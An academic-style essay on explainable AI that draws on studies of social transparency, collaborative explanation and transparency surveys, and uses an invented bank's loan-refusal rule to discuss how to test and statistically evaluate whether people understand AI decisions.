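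In Ehsan and Riedl's hospital example, an AI system decides the order in which radiologists look at cases, and a bad order can mean a late report or a neglected emergency patient. Designers often write explanations that encourage people to accept a system's output. Since the model will sometimes be wrong, Ehsan and Riedl ask whether some explanations should encourage reasonable scepticism instead. They suggest two ways to work this out with the hospital. Participatory design gives users a say at every stage and challenges the designer's power over them. In value-sensitive design, designers investigate what the people involved care about, for instance with cards that prompt discussion, and look for conflicts between administrators, insurers and radiologists.

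These methods can reveal a conflict without settling it. If administrators want faster reports and radiologists want time to check the order, someone still has to choose, and it will probably be the administrators. Participation therefore matters most when participants can change the decision as well as comment on it.

### Learning from colleagues' decisions

In another of Ehsan and Riedl's examples, an IT specialist buys computing capacity from a cloud provider. Buying too little could crash the company's services, and too much wastes money. An AI system recommends an amount and supports it with data on past use. But the specialist answers to several teams that depend on the purchase, and might be more willing to act after seeing that those teams had upvoted the recommendation.

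In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) developed this idea into "social transparency", which means showing users how other people have dealt with a system's recommendations. In four workshops, 21 people from eight technology companies said they wanted to know who had done what with the system, when and why. The researchers then interviewed 29 people who used AI systems or helped to build them, mostly in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare.

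Each interviewee played a salesperson whose AI system recommended a price of $100 and listed the factors behind it. After naming a price, they learned how often colleagues had sold at the recommended price, and read how three colleagues had handled earlier recommendations. Of the 29 interviewees, 26 then lowered their price. The average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10.

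Ehsan and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra information made people more cautious about the price. However, the exercise had no correct price, and no control group reconsidered their price without seeing the comments. One comment came from a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer, and interviewees often took this as permission to offer a discount themselves. These interviewees may have understood the situation better or copied a superior. The researchers describe their findings as formative, meaning that they should guide further design, not evaluate the idea.

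They expect social transparency to help at three levels, which the following table applies to a bank clerk.

| Level | What colleagues' past decisions can show | Example for a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | When the system has been right or wrong | It often misreads scanned payslips. |
| Decision | What else mattered in similar cases | An earlier applicant had just signed a better-paid employment contract. |
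| Organisation | What the organisation accepts, and who knows about what | The bank makes exceptions for new contracts, and one colleague handles them. |

The interviewees also saw drawbacks. Some did not want colleagues to see their past performance, and one warned that employers who like to monitor their staff would misuse the record. Others feared that people would follow the majority or the most senior person. Three comments were easy to read, but hundreds would not be, and busy professionals such as oncologists have little reason to spend time writing them.

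A bank could reduce some of these problems by leaving out colleagues' names. The interviewees ranked what colleagues did and why well above who they were, so clerks might lose little. Clerks would still need a way to contact the colleague who wrote a comment. To limit conformity, the bank could show colleagues' decisions only after a clerk has made a provisional judgment.

*Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) recommends social transparency for the era of large language models because it requires no change to the model and no access to its inner workings. This makes it practical for a bank that rents a model from another company. But social transparency records how people responded to a model's outputs, which may explain little about how the model produced them. The record can also become outdated when the developer changes the model.

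### Pooling what different people know

Some explanations require closer cooperation than reading a colleague's comment. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Thomas Herrmann describes a pump manufacturer whose employees have to work out explanations together. Its customer-service team monitors pumps at customers' sites using a program that raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold and a machine-learning system that looks for unusual patterns no existing rule covers.

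When the machine-learning system reports such a pattern, a data analyst can find out which combination of measurements triggered the report, but may not know whether the pattern matters. A service technician can help determine whether it indicates a fault or a rare but normal state. Once they understand the cause, they protect the customer's pump and add a rule to the older program, which can display the rule behind each alarm. The next time the pattern occurs, a technician can read the reason without an analyst's help. Someone in the team can also explain it to the customer in suitable terms.

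This is good evidence that explaining can require several people, but it comes from interviews and group discussions, and nobody tested what the technicians or customers understood. The interests in this example are also unusually well aligned, because the manufacturer and its customers all want the pumps to work. A bank, by contrast, may benefit if an applicant does not question a refusal.

Teams can lose the knowledge they need if nobody writes it down. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) cites a field study by Passi and Jackson in which a team had not properly documented how it built the model's features and chose its measures of success. This made the evaluation results ambiguous and the model's outputs hard to explain. At a bank, for example, a note on why "income" excludes overtime might let a clerk give the real reason years later.

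Video-game players had no such documentation when they tried to explain an automated moderation system to one another. In *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation*, Kou and Gui (2020) studied the online game *League of Legends*, whose developer, Riot Games, had used AI since 2014 to punish abusive behaviour. Penalties ranged from a chat ban to permanent suspension. In early 2019 the researchers collected 112 discussions with 3,970 comments from the game's official forum, where punished players often posted their chat logs and asked what they had done wrong.

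The players looked for three kinds of explanation. Some were about the community's norms, such as whether "braindead monkey" was only mildly offensive. Others were about the system, such as whether it took context into account. The rest were about what to do next, such as appealing to Riot's support staff or turning off chat with the opposing team. Kou and Gui interpret these discussions with activity theory, a framework from Soviet psychology for studying what people do together with shared tools, rules and a division of labour. On this view, the players were building shared knowledge, which researchers would miss by studying only one player at one screen.

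The players had some authority on norms, because the system used their reports of one another's behaviour, but much less on the system itself. One player wrote that the severity of the next penalty dropped a level about every three months, and another called this "dangerously untrue". Kou and Gui could not check such claims, because Riot had not published the technical details. They studied how players produced explanations and did not test whether these were correct. A community can pool knowledge only if someone has it and is willing to share it, and without that its members may agree on a mistake.

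### Who chooses the rule and what people see

The pump manufacturer's staff could turn what they learned into new rules. Herrmann's other case, the chassis division of a German car manufacturer with about 1,500 employees, shows how knowledge and authority can lie with different people. Software there warned of possible machine failures, and a plant operator had to inspect the machine after each warning, though many warnings were false. Interviews with an operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner revealed 77 challenges in introducing the software.

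Operators knew the machines well enough to help adjust the warnings. But managers feared that some would adjust them to avoid maintenance work, and considered letting only a few "key users" make changes. The operators' side objected that key users would be too far from the machines to judge. One proposed compromise would let operators make provisional changes, which a team would review before they became permanent. The case shows that an organisation may give authority over a system to people who understand it less well because it does not trust those who understand it better. It doesn't show which arrangement would have worked best, since all of them were still proposals under discussion.

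The choice of rule can also affect understanding directly. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on group recommendations. Its 271 participants read about imaginary groups of five friends, four with similar tastes and one with different tastes, who had rated ten restaurants from 1 to 5. A system chose the restaurant with the highest total rating, the highest minimum rating ("least misery"), or the most ratings above 3 ("approval voting").

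Suppose the friends give one restaurant 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and another 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. The first wins on total rating, 21 to 18, and on the number of ratings above 3. The second wins under least misery because its lowest rating is 3 instead of 1. The choice of rule therefore determines how much one unhappy friend's rating counts.

Participants received no explanation, a sentence about the rule, or a sentence and a chart. They then predicted recommendations, looked for changes that would alter them, and identified errors. The explanations had no statistically significant effect on how well participants did these tasks or how well they thought they understood the system. The choice of rule affected both. People scored better with the least misery rule than with approval voting, and felt they understood the highest total rule better than approval voting.

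The sentence may still have helped a little. On the published averages, people who read it were about six percentage points ahead of those without an explanation, with a rough 95% confidence interval from one point behind to 14 ahead. Everyone had also practised on six examples, from which they could work out much of the rule themselves. Participants worked alone on imaginary groups, so the experiment did not test how real friends explain a choice to one another. Still, it suggests that an organisation can sometimes make decisions easier to understand by choosing a simpler rule, though the person writing the explanation may have no authority to do so.

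Organisations also decide what to disclose. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI systems or products and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 28% of the users said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers.

Participants rated the importance of 13 features, such as sources, confidence indicators and independent audits, and said whether an AI tool they used had them. Users, builders and policymakers considered the features about equally important, with average ratings of 82 to 84 out of 100. But among those who gave a definite answer, availability averaged 47% for users, 65% for builders and 60% for policymakers. The gap between importance and availability was about twice as large for users as for builders.

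Smith and colleagues see this as a sign of power, since builders have more influence over which features exist. Another explanation is that builders know where to look. System cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, were familiar to 73% of builders but only 29% of users. The groups may also have had different tools in mind. The survey measured what people believed was available, not what they understood, so it can't show that better disclosure would improve understanding. But it gives a bank reason to doubt that a technical document on its website will reach its customers.

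A bank may disclose little about its rules so that applicants cannot exploit them. The invented bank's rule caps each loan's instalment at 20% of monthly income but ignores other debts. An applicant who earns 2,000 a month and understands this could split a refused loan of 12,000 into two loans of 6,000. Over 24 months, each would cost 250 a month and pass, although together they would exceed the limit of 400. Keeping the rule secret would also prevent honest applicants from checking the bank's decisions, so the bank would do better to count existing instalments and publish the improved rule.

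### Understanding, adoption and accountability

A sceptic could say that all this is about getting people to adopt a system, or about who answers for its mistakes, and not about understanding. Some of the evidence supports this objection. Ehsan and Riedl say that social factors may be as important as technology to the "adoption of explanation technologies", and the experiment they propose for cloud purchases would measure people's confidence in acting on a recommendation. An upvote can raise confidence without teaching anyone why the recommended capacity is right. In the interviews by Ehsan and colleagues, a security analyst described protection from blame, saying that people feel safer if at least one colleague has done something similar with the AI because this spreads the risk.

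The objection is weaker when colleagues give reasons. A salesperson who reads that a client's budget shrank during the pandemic learns something relevant to the price, and can infer that the discount may be unnecessary once the client recovers. Whether this helps the salesperson understand the AI depends on what is being explained. The client's budget can't explain why the model recommended $100, because the model did not consider it, but it may be essential to deciding whether to accept the recommendation. Ehsan and colleagues are mostly interested in that decision, so they and their critics may be explaining different things.

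An explanation of a refused loan should cover the bank's whole decision, because the applicant wants to know why the bank refused, and the software's output may be only part of the answer. If a clerk typed in the income or a manager declined to make an exception, their actions belong in the explanation. The applicant then has to understand social facts too, and a cognitive model can accommodate these by including the bank's staff and procedures in what is to be explained.

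An experiment could separate understanding from confidence. One group of clerks would see only an AI recommendation, a second would also see that colleagues had approved it, and a third would see the recommendation with the colleagues' reasons but not their names. All would then receive a new case in which those reasons no longer applied. Clerks who had understood the reasons should change their decision, while those who had only gained confidence would probably repeat it.

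Accountability also differs from understanding, so a designer who wants both has to provide for each. A bank manager might compensate everyone who complains without ever finding out what went wrong, while a clerk who knows exactly what happened might be unable to do anything about it.

### Dividing the understanding of a refusal

At least four people may need to understand a refusal by the invented bank, but they do not need the same knowledge. They are the applicant, the clerk, the model owner (the employee responsible for the lending software) and an auditor who checks the bank's decisions.

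| Person | What they need to understand | What they need to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The 20% rule, the income the bank used and where that figure came from | Judge whether the figures are right, then object or look for a loan that would pass |
| Clerk | What the bank counts as income, and which mistakes are common | Compare the record with the applicant's documents and stop a doubtful refusal |
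| Model owner | How information enters the software, and for which applicants it may be wrong | Correct the software and find others affected by the same mistake |
| Auditor | What the rule is for, and how the rule or the records could fail | Follow a decision from the payslip to the refusal and demand a correction |

The clerk can do this job with a shallow comprehension of the software but needs deep enabledness in handling documents and unusual cases. The auditor needs to comprehend the whole process but does not have to run the software or calm an angry customer. A single page for all four would probably be too technical for the applicant and too superficial for the auditor.

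*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests that organisations may need two systems, one to help experts validate a model and another to explain its results to end users. This would suit the differences in the table, but an auditor might approve an accurate technical account while customers receive a persuasive text that gives other reasons. Both systems should therefore use the same record of each decision, including the income, date and rule, and the auditor should read what customers receive.

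The table leaves out what each person wants. The applicant wants a loan, the clerk may want a shorter queue, and the model owner may want fewer requests for changes. A value-sensitive exercise could reveal these conflicts before the bank assigns the work. For example, a clerk whose bonus depends on the number of customers served has a reason not to compare every record with a payslip, however well they understand why the check matters.

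### When nobody can act on the whole

Suppose an applicant earns 2,400 every four weeks and asks to borrow 12,000 over 24 months. A year has 13 four-week periods, so the applicant's monthly income is 2,400 × 13 ÷ 12 = 2,600, and the limit on instalments should be 520 a month. But the software treats the amount on the payslip as a month's pay. It calculates a limit of 480 and refuses the loan, because the instalment would be 500.

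Each of the four people understands something relevant. The applicant sees an income of 2,400 on the page, recognises it from the payslip and finds nothing wrong. The clerk has noticed that the bank often refuses people who are paid every four weeks, but the record matches the payslip, so there seems to be nothing to correct. The model owner knows that the formula requires a monthly figure and has checked the calculation, but never sees a payslip. The auditor compares 100 refusals with the recorded incomes and finds that all the refusals follow the rule.

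Unlike a cockpit crew, the bank's staff do not share what they know, so even as a group they do not understand the refusal. Improving any one person's explanation might not help. The applicant, for example, can already state the rule and apply it correctly to the figure on the page.

A short meeting between the clerk and the model owner would probably uncover the mistake, but the applicant might still not get the loan. The clerk might be allowed to correct only figures that differ from the documents, the model owner might need the lending department's permission to change the software, and the auditor might report once a year. In that case, none of them could fix the problem in time, even though they all understood it.

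The bank therefore needs to link what people know to the authority to act on it. It could let clerks suspend a refusal but not approve the loan, which would let them use their experience while limiting favouritism. A named person with the power to reverse the decision and order a change to the software should have to respond within a few days. The auditor should start some checks from applicants' payslips instead of the bank's records. The applicant's page should show "2,400 a month, taken from your latest payslip", so that someone paid every four weeks might notice the error.

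The bank also has to find earlier applicants with the same problem. For people paid every four weeks, the correct limit is one-twelfth (about 8.3%) higher than the one the software calculated. The model owner can list all refusals in which the instalment exceeded the calculated limit by no more than one-twelfth. But if the bank never recorded how often people were paid, it will have to write to everyone on the list and ask.

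## Testing whether understanding has been reached

Some people the bank writes to will reply that everything is clear. The bank then has to decide how far to trust that reply, because people can feel they understand an explanation without having learned anything from it.

### Satisfied explainees

Subjective understanding is what explainees believe they have understood, and objective understanding is what they have actually understood. Buschmeier and colleagues expect the two to differ, and think people misjudge their comprehension more easily than their enabledness. This is plausible, because someone who fails to find a suitable loan will notice, while someone with a false idea of the rule may never see it contradicted.

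*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether satisfaction can be used to tell useful explanations from empty ones. In the study, 189 people in the United States chose the age at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each one. A third received no explanations. Another third received useful ones, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. The rest received empty ones, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this person. Everyone then worked through ten new cases without help.

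In the new cases, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 after none. But people were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or empty, so a designer relying on a satisfaction survey would have had no reason to prefer either.

The advantage of useful explanations over none is less certain. It was not statistically significant when measured by the error in years (p = 0.07), but it was when measured by the bonus participants earned for accuracy (p = 0.04). The bonus fell by a quarter of its full value for each year of error, so all errors of four years or more earned nothing. The result therefore depends on how much large errors count, which a designer should decide before the test. On the loan website, a proposal fails whether its instalment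 is 1 or 100 over the limit, so it makes sense to count how many of the applicant's proposals would pass.

Participants gave their ratings after the test, when they had seen their errors and bonuses. Those with smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (the correlation with error was −0.39), so some of them may have been rating their own results rather than the session. The bank should ask for ratings before it tells people how they did.

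An evaluation could ask people to rate their own understanding before and after a test. Shymanski and colleagues cite an XAI study by Chromik and others in which people rated their understanding lower after taking a test. A large drop would suggest that the explanation had given people false confidence. Nimmo and colleagues found almost no correlation between self-ratings and test scores, so the ratings are a poor measure of what people know. They are still worth collecting because people act on how well they think they understand. For example, an applicant who understands the rule but doubts their own understanding may not dare to object to a mistake.

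### Claiming and demonstrating

An applicant who says "I understand" may not believe it. Mondada (2011) notes in *Understanding as an embodied, situated and sequential achievement in interaction* that people use such statements for other purposes, such as ending a task. A customer with a queue behind them, for example, might say it to finish sooner.

Mondada explains the difference between claiming and demonstrating understanding with an example invented by the sociologist Harvey Sacks. Someone asks where a visitor is staying, and the visitor answers "Pacific Palisades". If the person asking replies "Oh, Pacific Palisades", they only claim to understand, because anyone can repeat a name. They demonstrate understanding if they add something the visitor had not mentioned, as in "Oh, at the west side of town". A wrong addition, such as "in the center of town", is also useful because the visitor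 can correct it.

Buschmeier and colleagues want XAI systems to make the same distinction between claiming understanding and demonstrating it. Users claim understanding when they acknowledge an explanation or report high satisfaction, and demonstrate it when they carry out an action or ask a question that depends on having understood. If the loan assistant explains the 20% rule and the applicant types "OK, 20%", that is very little evidence of understanding. If the applicant asks whether 30 months would be long enough, that is much better evidence.

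People also demonstrate understanding without words. Hindmarsh, Reynolds and Dunne (2011), in *Exhibiting understanding*, analysed video recordings from a clinic where student dentists treated real patients. Supervisors judged students' understanding from what they said, when they said it, and what their bodies were doing at the time. A misjudgement could affect the patient as well as the student's training. Buschmeier and colleagues describe one kind of case, in which a student claims to understand a procedure but moves to look into the patient's mouth in a way that shows they do not.

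The analysis rests on a series of illustrative examples, which are good evidence of what supervisors pay attention to but do not establish how often their judgements are right. Dentistry is also a physical skill, so posture probably reveals more about a dentist's understanding than about a loan applicant's. Still, an observer in a bank branch could ask an applicant to check the recorded income and watch whether they look at the payslip. A website can only record clicks and pauses, and a long pause might mean that the applicant is reading carefully or has taken a phone call.

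Mondada goes further and treats understanding as something people achieve together in public, through how each turn responds to the last, rather than as a mental process. This works well in conversation without a separate test, because people can correct a misunderstanding as soon as a reply reveals it. A printed refusal allows no such exchange, and its reader may have to write an objection alone a week later, so the bank needs to know what the reader can do by then.

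### Matching the tasks to the target

A demonstration of understanding is only useful if it tests what the explanation was meant to teach. The following tasks suit the example of the invented bank, which refused to lend 12,000 over 24 months to someone who earns 2,000 a month.

| Target | Task | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow comprehension | Summarise why the bank refused. | The instalment was too high for the income. |
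| Shallow enabledness | Predict whether 7,000 over 20 months would pass, then find a term at which 12,000 would. | Yes, at 350 a month. At least 30 months. |
| Deep comprehension | Explain how a larger loan can pass when a smaller one fails. | The rule limits only the instalment, and a longer term lowers it. |
| Deep enabledness | The bank starts to deduct existing instalments from the limit. Someone earns 2,400 and already pays 120 a month. How much can they borrow over 24 months? | 8,640, because the limit of 480 falls to 360. |
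| Ability to assess a refusal | Compare several refusals with the applicants' payslips and say which are mistaken. | Objects to the refusals based on a wrong income and accepts the others. |

The tasks for shallow and deep enabledness follow advice from Buschmeier and colleagues, who suggest testing shallower enabledness with tasks very similar to those in the explanation and deeper enabledness with modified ones, while letting people use outside resources for both. For depth, they draw on the educational researcher David Perkins, who held that understanding shows when people can think and act flexibly with what they know. People can show this flexibility by adapting the 20% rule to a change in the bank's policy, rather than just repeating it.

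Whether a task is unfamiliar depends on the explanation. If one version of the page includes an example with existing debts, its readers can solve the fourth task by copying the method, while readers of a version without that example have to work out the method themselves. The designer should therefore check every task against every version of the page.

The last task has to include some correct refusals. Otherwise, an applicant who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

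Asking people why their answer is right also helps. Buschmeier and colleagues suggest that someone who completes a task but cannot explain how probably has shallower comprehension. They add that this may be a temporary stage in learning, so the designer should not treat it as a failure if the goal was only to find a suitable loan.

Researchers have used most of these kinds of task. Speith and colleagues describe a study by Piltaver and others in which people validated parts of a decision tree (assessing), worked out its output for a given case (predicting), and identified which values would have to change to alter a classification (intervening). Speith and colleagues know of no study that has tested people's ability to design a system.

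### Running the test

For the loan page, the designer could proceed as follows:

1. Check that the rule and all the figures on the page are correct.
2. Recruit people like those who will use the page, and test them where they would use it.
3. Assign them at random to the new page, the old page or an empty explanation.
4. Ask how well they think they understand the refusal.
5. Give them the tasks that match the target, with a pass mark chosen in advance.
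6. Test them again some weeks later with different figures.

The designer can complete step 1 without users, but the other steps involve them. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) reserves the term "human-centered" for evaluation with users in the context of use. The designer can compare the new page with an empty explanation, such as a statement that the bank assessed the application using the information the applicant supplied. If the new page does no better, its content has not helped. This comparison should use imaginary refusals, because real applicants need a meaningful explanation.

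The procedure does not measure what people knew beforehand, though random assignment makes the groups similar on average. Buschmeier and colleagues describe a way to measure prior knowledge with true-or-false questions, self-ratings and questions about how often people have dealt with the subject. But such questions can influence what people learn, as Fichtel and colleagues feared. To check for this, the designer could give the questions to a random half of the participants. If this half does better in the final test, the questions have probably taught people something.

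### Interactions and later outcomes

A score after one reading doesn't show how the applicant came to understand the decision or whether that understanding lasts. The evaluation chapters of *Social explainable AI*, edited by Rohlfing and colleagues, cover both. In *Measuring the Outcome of sXAI*, Thommes (2026) classifies measures as subjective or objective and as short-term or long-term. For the loan assistant, a short-term subjective measure would be how well applicants think they understand the refusal right after the conversation, and a long-term one would be whether they still feel able to deal with the bank six months later. The short-term objective measures could be the tasks in the table, and a long-term one could be how applicants handle another application.

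Thommes criticises researchers for not stating whether they want to measure people's inner state, their behaviour, or how well person and AI perform together. Joint performance can be high without understanding. For example, if an applicant accepts every loan the assistant suggests, the pair may perform very well even though the applicant has understood nothing. Thommes also objects that many researchers invent their own questionnaires, which makes their results hard to combine, and that most measures cannot capture reactance, in which people feel or do the opposite of what was intended. An applicant who feels pushed towards a smaller loan might insist on the original amount, and the bank would miss this if it counted only acceptances.

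To measure the interaction, the bank could record how many of the applicant's mistakes the assistant noticed, how many the applicant then corrected, and who raised each topic. None of these measures understanding on its own. An applicant who makes no mistakes gives the assistant nothing to correct, and a long conversation may reflect either interest or confusion. These records do help explain test scores, for example when applicants do badly because the assistant kept overlooking the same error.

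Long-term results are harder to interpret because people learn from other sources in the meantime. Thommes, Främling and Wrede argue that repeated interactions and second-hand knowledge strongly affect how people think and behave, but experiments usually leave them out. An applicant who has understood the 20% rule may explain it to a neighbour who received the old page, which would make the old page seem better than it is. The bank could reduce this problem by assigning whole branches to one page or the other, though it would need many branches for a fair comparison.

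The bank should also follow up applicants who never apply again, since they may have given up because of the explanation. According to Thommes, most studies look only at short-term outcomes, so the bank will find little research to guide it. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Article by Prof. Peters in the journal Information Systems Frontiers* describes a wider gap in knowledge about how explanations affect users' perceptions and, through them, real-world outcomes. To address this gap, researchers reviewed 107 experimental user studies and developed a conceptual framework.

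### Two designs with the same average

Suppose the bank tests two pages, one with plain text and one with a calculator. Half the participants have borrowed money before and half have not. Their average scores are:

| Page | Have borrowed before | First-time borrowers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Calculator | 85% | 65% | 75% |

The calculator raises the scores of experienced borrowers by ten points and lowers those of first-time borrowers by ten. The two effects cancel out in the last column, so a bank that looked only there would conclude that the choice of page makes no difference. Testing more people would only make the bank more certain that the overall averages are equal. The test is not simply harder for first-time borrowers, since they do as well as the others with the text page.

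The overall average also depends on who takes part. If 90% of the participants had borrowed before, the calculator page would average 83% and appear clearly better, although it would still be worse for first-time borrowers. In *Evaluation Principles*, Thommes (2026) argues more generally that optimising for the mean neglects what someone explains, to whom, why, when and where. Thommes recommends controlling for these factors or randomising them.

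The problem would be hard to detect from the spread of the scores. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard deviation is also 20 across everyone with the text page and about 22.4 across everyone with the calculator page. With 64 people per page, a difference that small could easily arise by chance. Fichtel and colleagues had to rely on a similar clue when they suspected that some people had benefited in a way the averages did not show.

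To find the difference, the bank has to ask participants whether they have borrowed before and include the answer in the analysis. In the equation below, "calculator" is 1 for people who saw the calculator page and 0 for the others, and "experience" is 1 for people who have borrowed before and 0 for the others. The averages in the table then correspond to

score = 75 − 10 × calculator + 0 × experience + 20 × calculator × experience

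The last term, the interaction, measures how much the effect of the calculator differs between the two groups, which here is 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size at the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs about 32 people in each of the four combinations of page and group, or 128 in all. If the scores with the calculator were 80% and 70% instead, the interaction would be half as large and the bank would need about four times as many people.

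The sample's composition matters as much as its size. If only 13 of the 128 participants were first-time borrowers, the chance of detecting the 20-point interaction would fall to about 40%. The bank should recruit equal numbers of first-time and repeat borrowers, even if most of its customers have borrowed before, and weight the results afterwards if it wants an average for all customers.

Comparing the two pages separately within each group is a poor substitute. Each comparison, between two sets of 32 people, would detect a ten-point difference only about half the time. The bank could easily find a significant benefit for experienced borrowers and no significant effect for the others, and wrongly conclude that the calculator is harmless.

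The bank should also choose the groups before seeing the results. If the calculator made no difference to anyone and the bank tried 20 unrelated ways of dividing its customers, it would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one significant interaction. If left-handed and right-handed applicants unexpectedly differ, the bank should run another test before adding a page for either group.

### Comparing the two models

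The same approach can compare the cognitive model with the socio-technical one. If only an individual's comprehension and enabledness matter, good tests of both should predict how well the person copes with the system later, and information about the person's surroundings should add little to the prediction.

The bank could give applicants the individual tests straight after the explanation. Three months later, it would show each applicant a refusal they have not seen before and ask them to find the best available option or recognise that there is none. Getting a loan would be a poor measure of success because it also depends on opportunity, which the nurse had and the pensioner lacked.

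The researchers would then fit two equations to the results:

P(success) = F(a + b₁C + b₂E)

P(success) = F(a + b₁C + b₂E + b₃X + b₄I + b₅R)

C and E are the scores for comprehension and enabledness. X describes the context, such as whether the person has someone to ask. I describes the earlier interaction with the assistant, and R is the person's role, such as applicant or clerk. The function F converts the total into a probability.

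The researchers have to estimate the weights (a and the b's) from one set of people and compare the predictions on another. Adding a variable never makes an equation fit the original data worse, even if the variable is irrelevant, such as shoe size. But an irrelevant variable usually makes the predictions for new people slightly worse.

In a simple example, 200 new people have identical test scores. Of the 100 who have someone to ask, 80 succeed, and of the 100 who do not, 40 succeed. The equation with test scores alone can at best give everyone a 60% chance of success, while the broader equation can give the two groups 80% and 40%. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). It would fall from 0.24 to 0.20, a clear improvement.

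Such an improvement would fit the causal claim that social factors change what people understand, but it could have other causes. People with someone to ask may be more used to paperwork, or may know things that a short test missed. Random assignment can help narrow down the cause, but its timing matters. Researchers could randomly choose some people to read the explanation with a queue waiting behind them, then give everyone the individual test without a queue. If the people who had the queue score lower, it reduced what they learned, which directly supports the causal claim. If researchers introduce the queue only for the later task, and people with the queue do worse than people with equal test scores but no queue, it affected how they used their understanding.

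Neither result would settle the constitutive claim that social factors are part of understanding. A supporter of the cognitive model can say that understanding and favourable surroundings together lead to success, while a supporter of the constitutive claim can count those surroundings as part of the understanding. Both can use the second equation with the same weights, so they would make the same predictions. Similarly, a forecast of a runner's time improves if it includes the wind speed or the type of prosthetic leg the runner wears. People might well regard the leg as part of the runner, but hardly the wind, and they cannot tell from the forecast's accuracy whether they are right.

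Finding that context does not improve prediction would be informative only if the participants' contexts varied. Context could not explain any difference between participants who all read the page alone at home. But if the study included people in many situations and roles, and measured these well, the same finding would suggest that the bank can judge this page by individual scores.

A version of this study could also test the evidential claim that observers need social information to find out what someone has understood. Raters would watch recordings of applicants using the page in a branch and, like the dental supervisors, judge from speech, timing and movement how well each one understood it. If adding their judgements to the test scores improved the prediction, the recordings would contain evidence that was not in the scores. The raters should not know the scores, because they might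 base their judgements on them.

### Whether the broader model can be measured

A sceptic could object that context has no limits and that "socio-technical relations" could mean almost anything. If so, supporters of the broader model could explain any result afterwards by citing an unrecorded circumstance.

The objection is fair against the general model, but supporters can answer it by naming the factors they consider important before they collect data. They can record whether an applicant had help, and two raters can check whether they agree on how often the assistant overlooked a mistake. The bank's power over applicants also has measurable effects, such as the share of justified objections that lead to a correction, how long corrections take, and whether both differ between groups of customers. If the named factors do not improve prediction, the supporters were wrong about those factors.

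The number of participants needed is a harder problem. Five yes-or-no factors produce 32 combinations, so with 32 people in each, the bank would need 1,024 participants. It will usually have to choose one or two factors, and observation can help it choose. Watching a few dozen applicants might reveal that many of them ask a relative for help before answering, which would make help from relatives a better factor to test than the time of day.

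No experiment of this kind can measure whether the applicant's understanding includes the relative's help or is entirely in the applicant's mind. Buschmeier and colleagues call understanding a latent construct, which researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from what people do. A supporter of the cognitive model who dismisses the broader one as unmeasurable would have to explain why it is acceptable to infer comprehension but not the influence of a sister or a queue.
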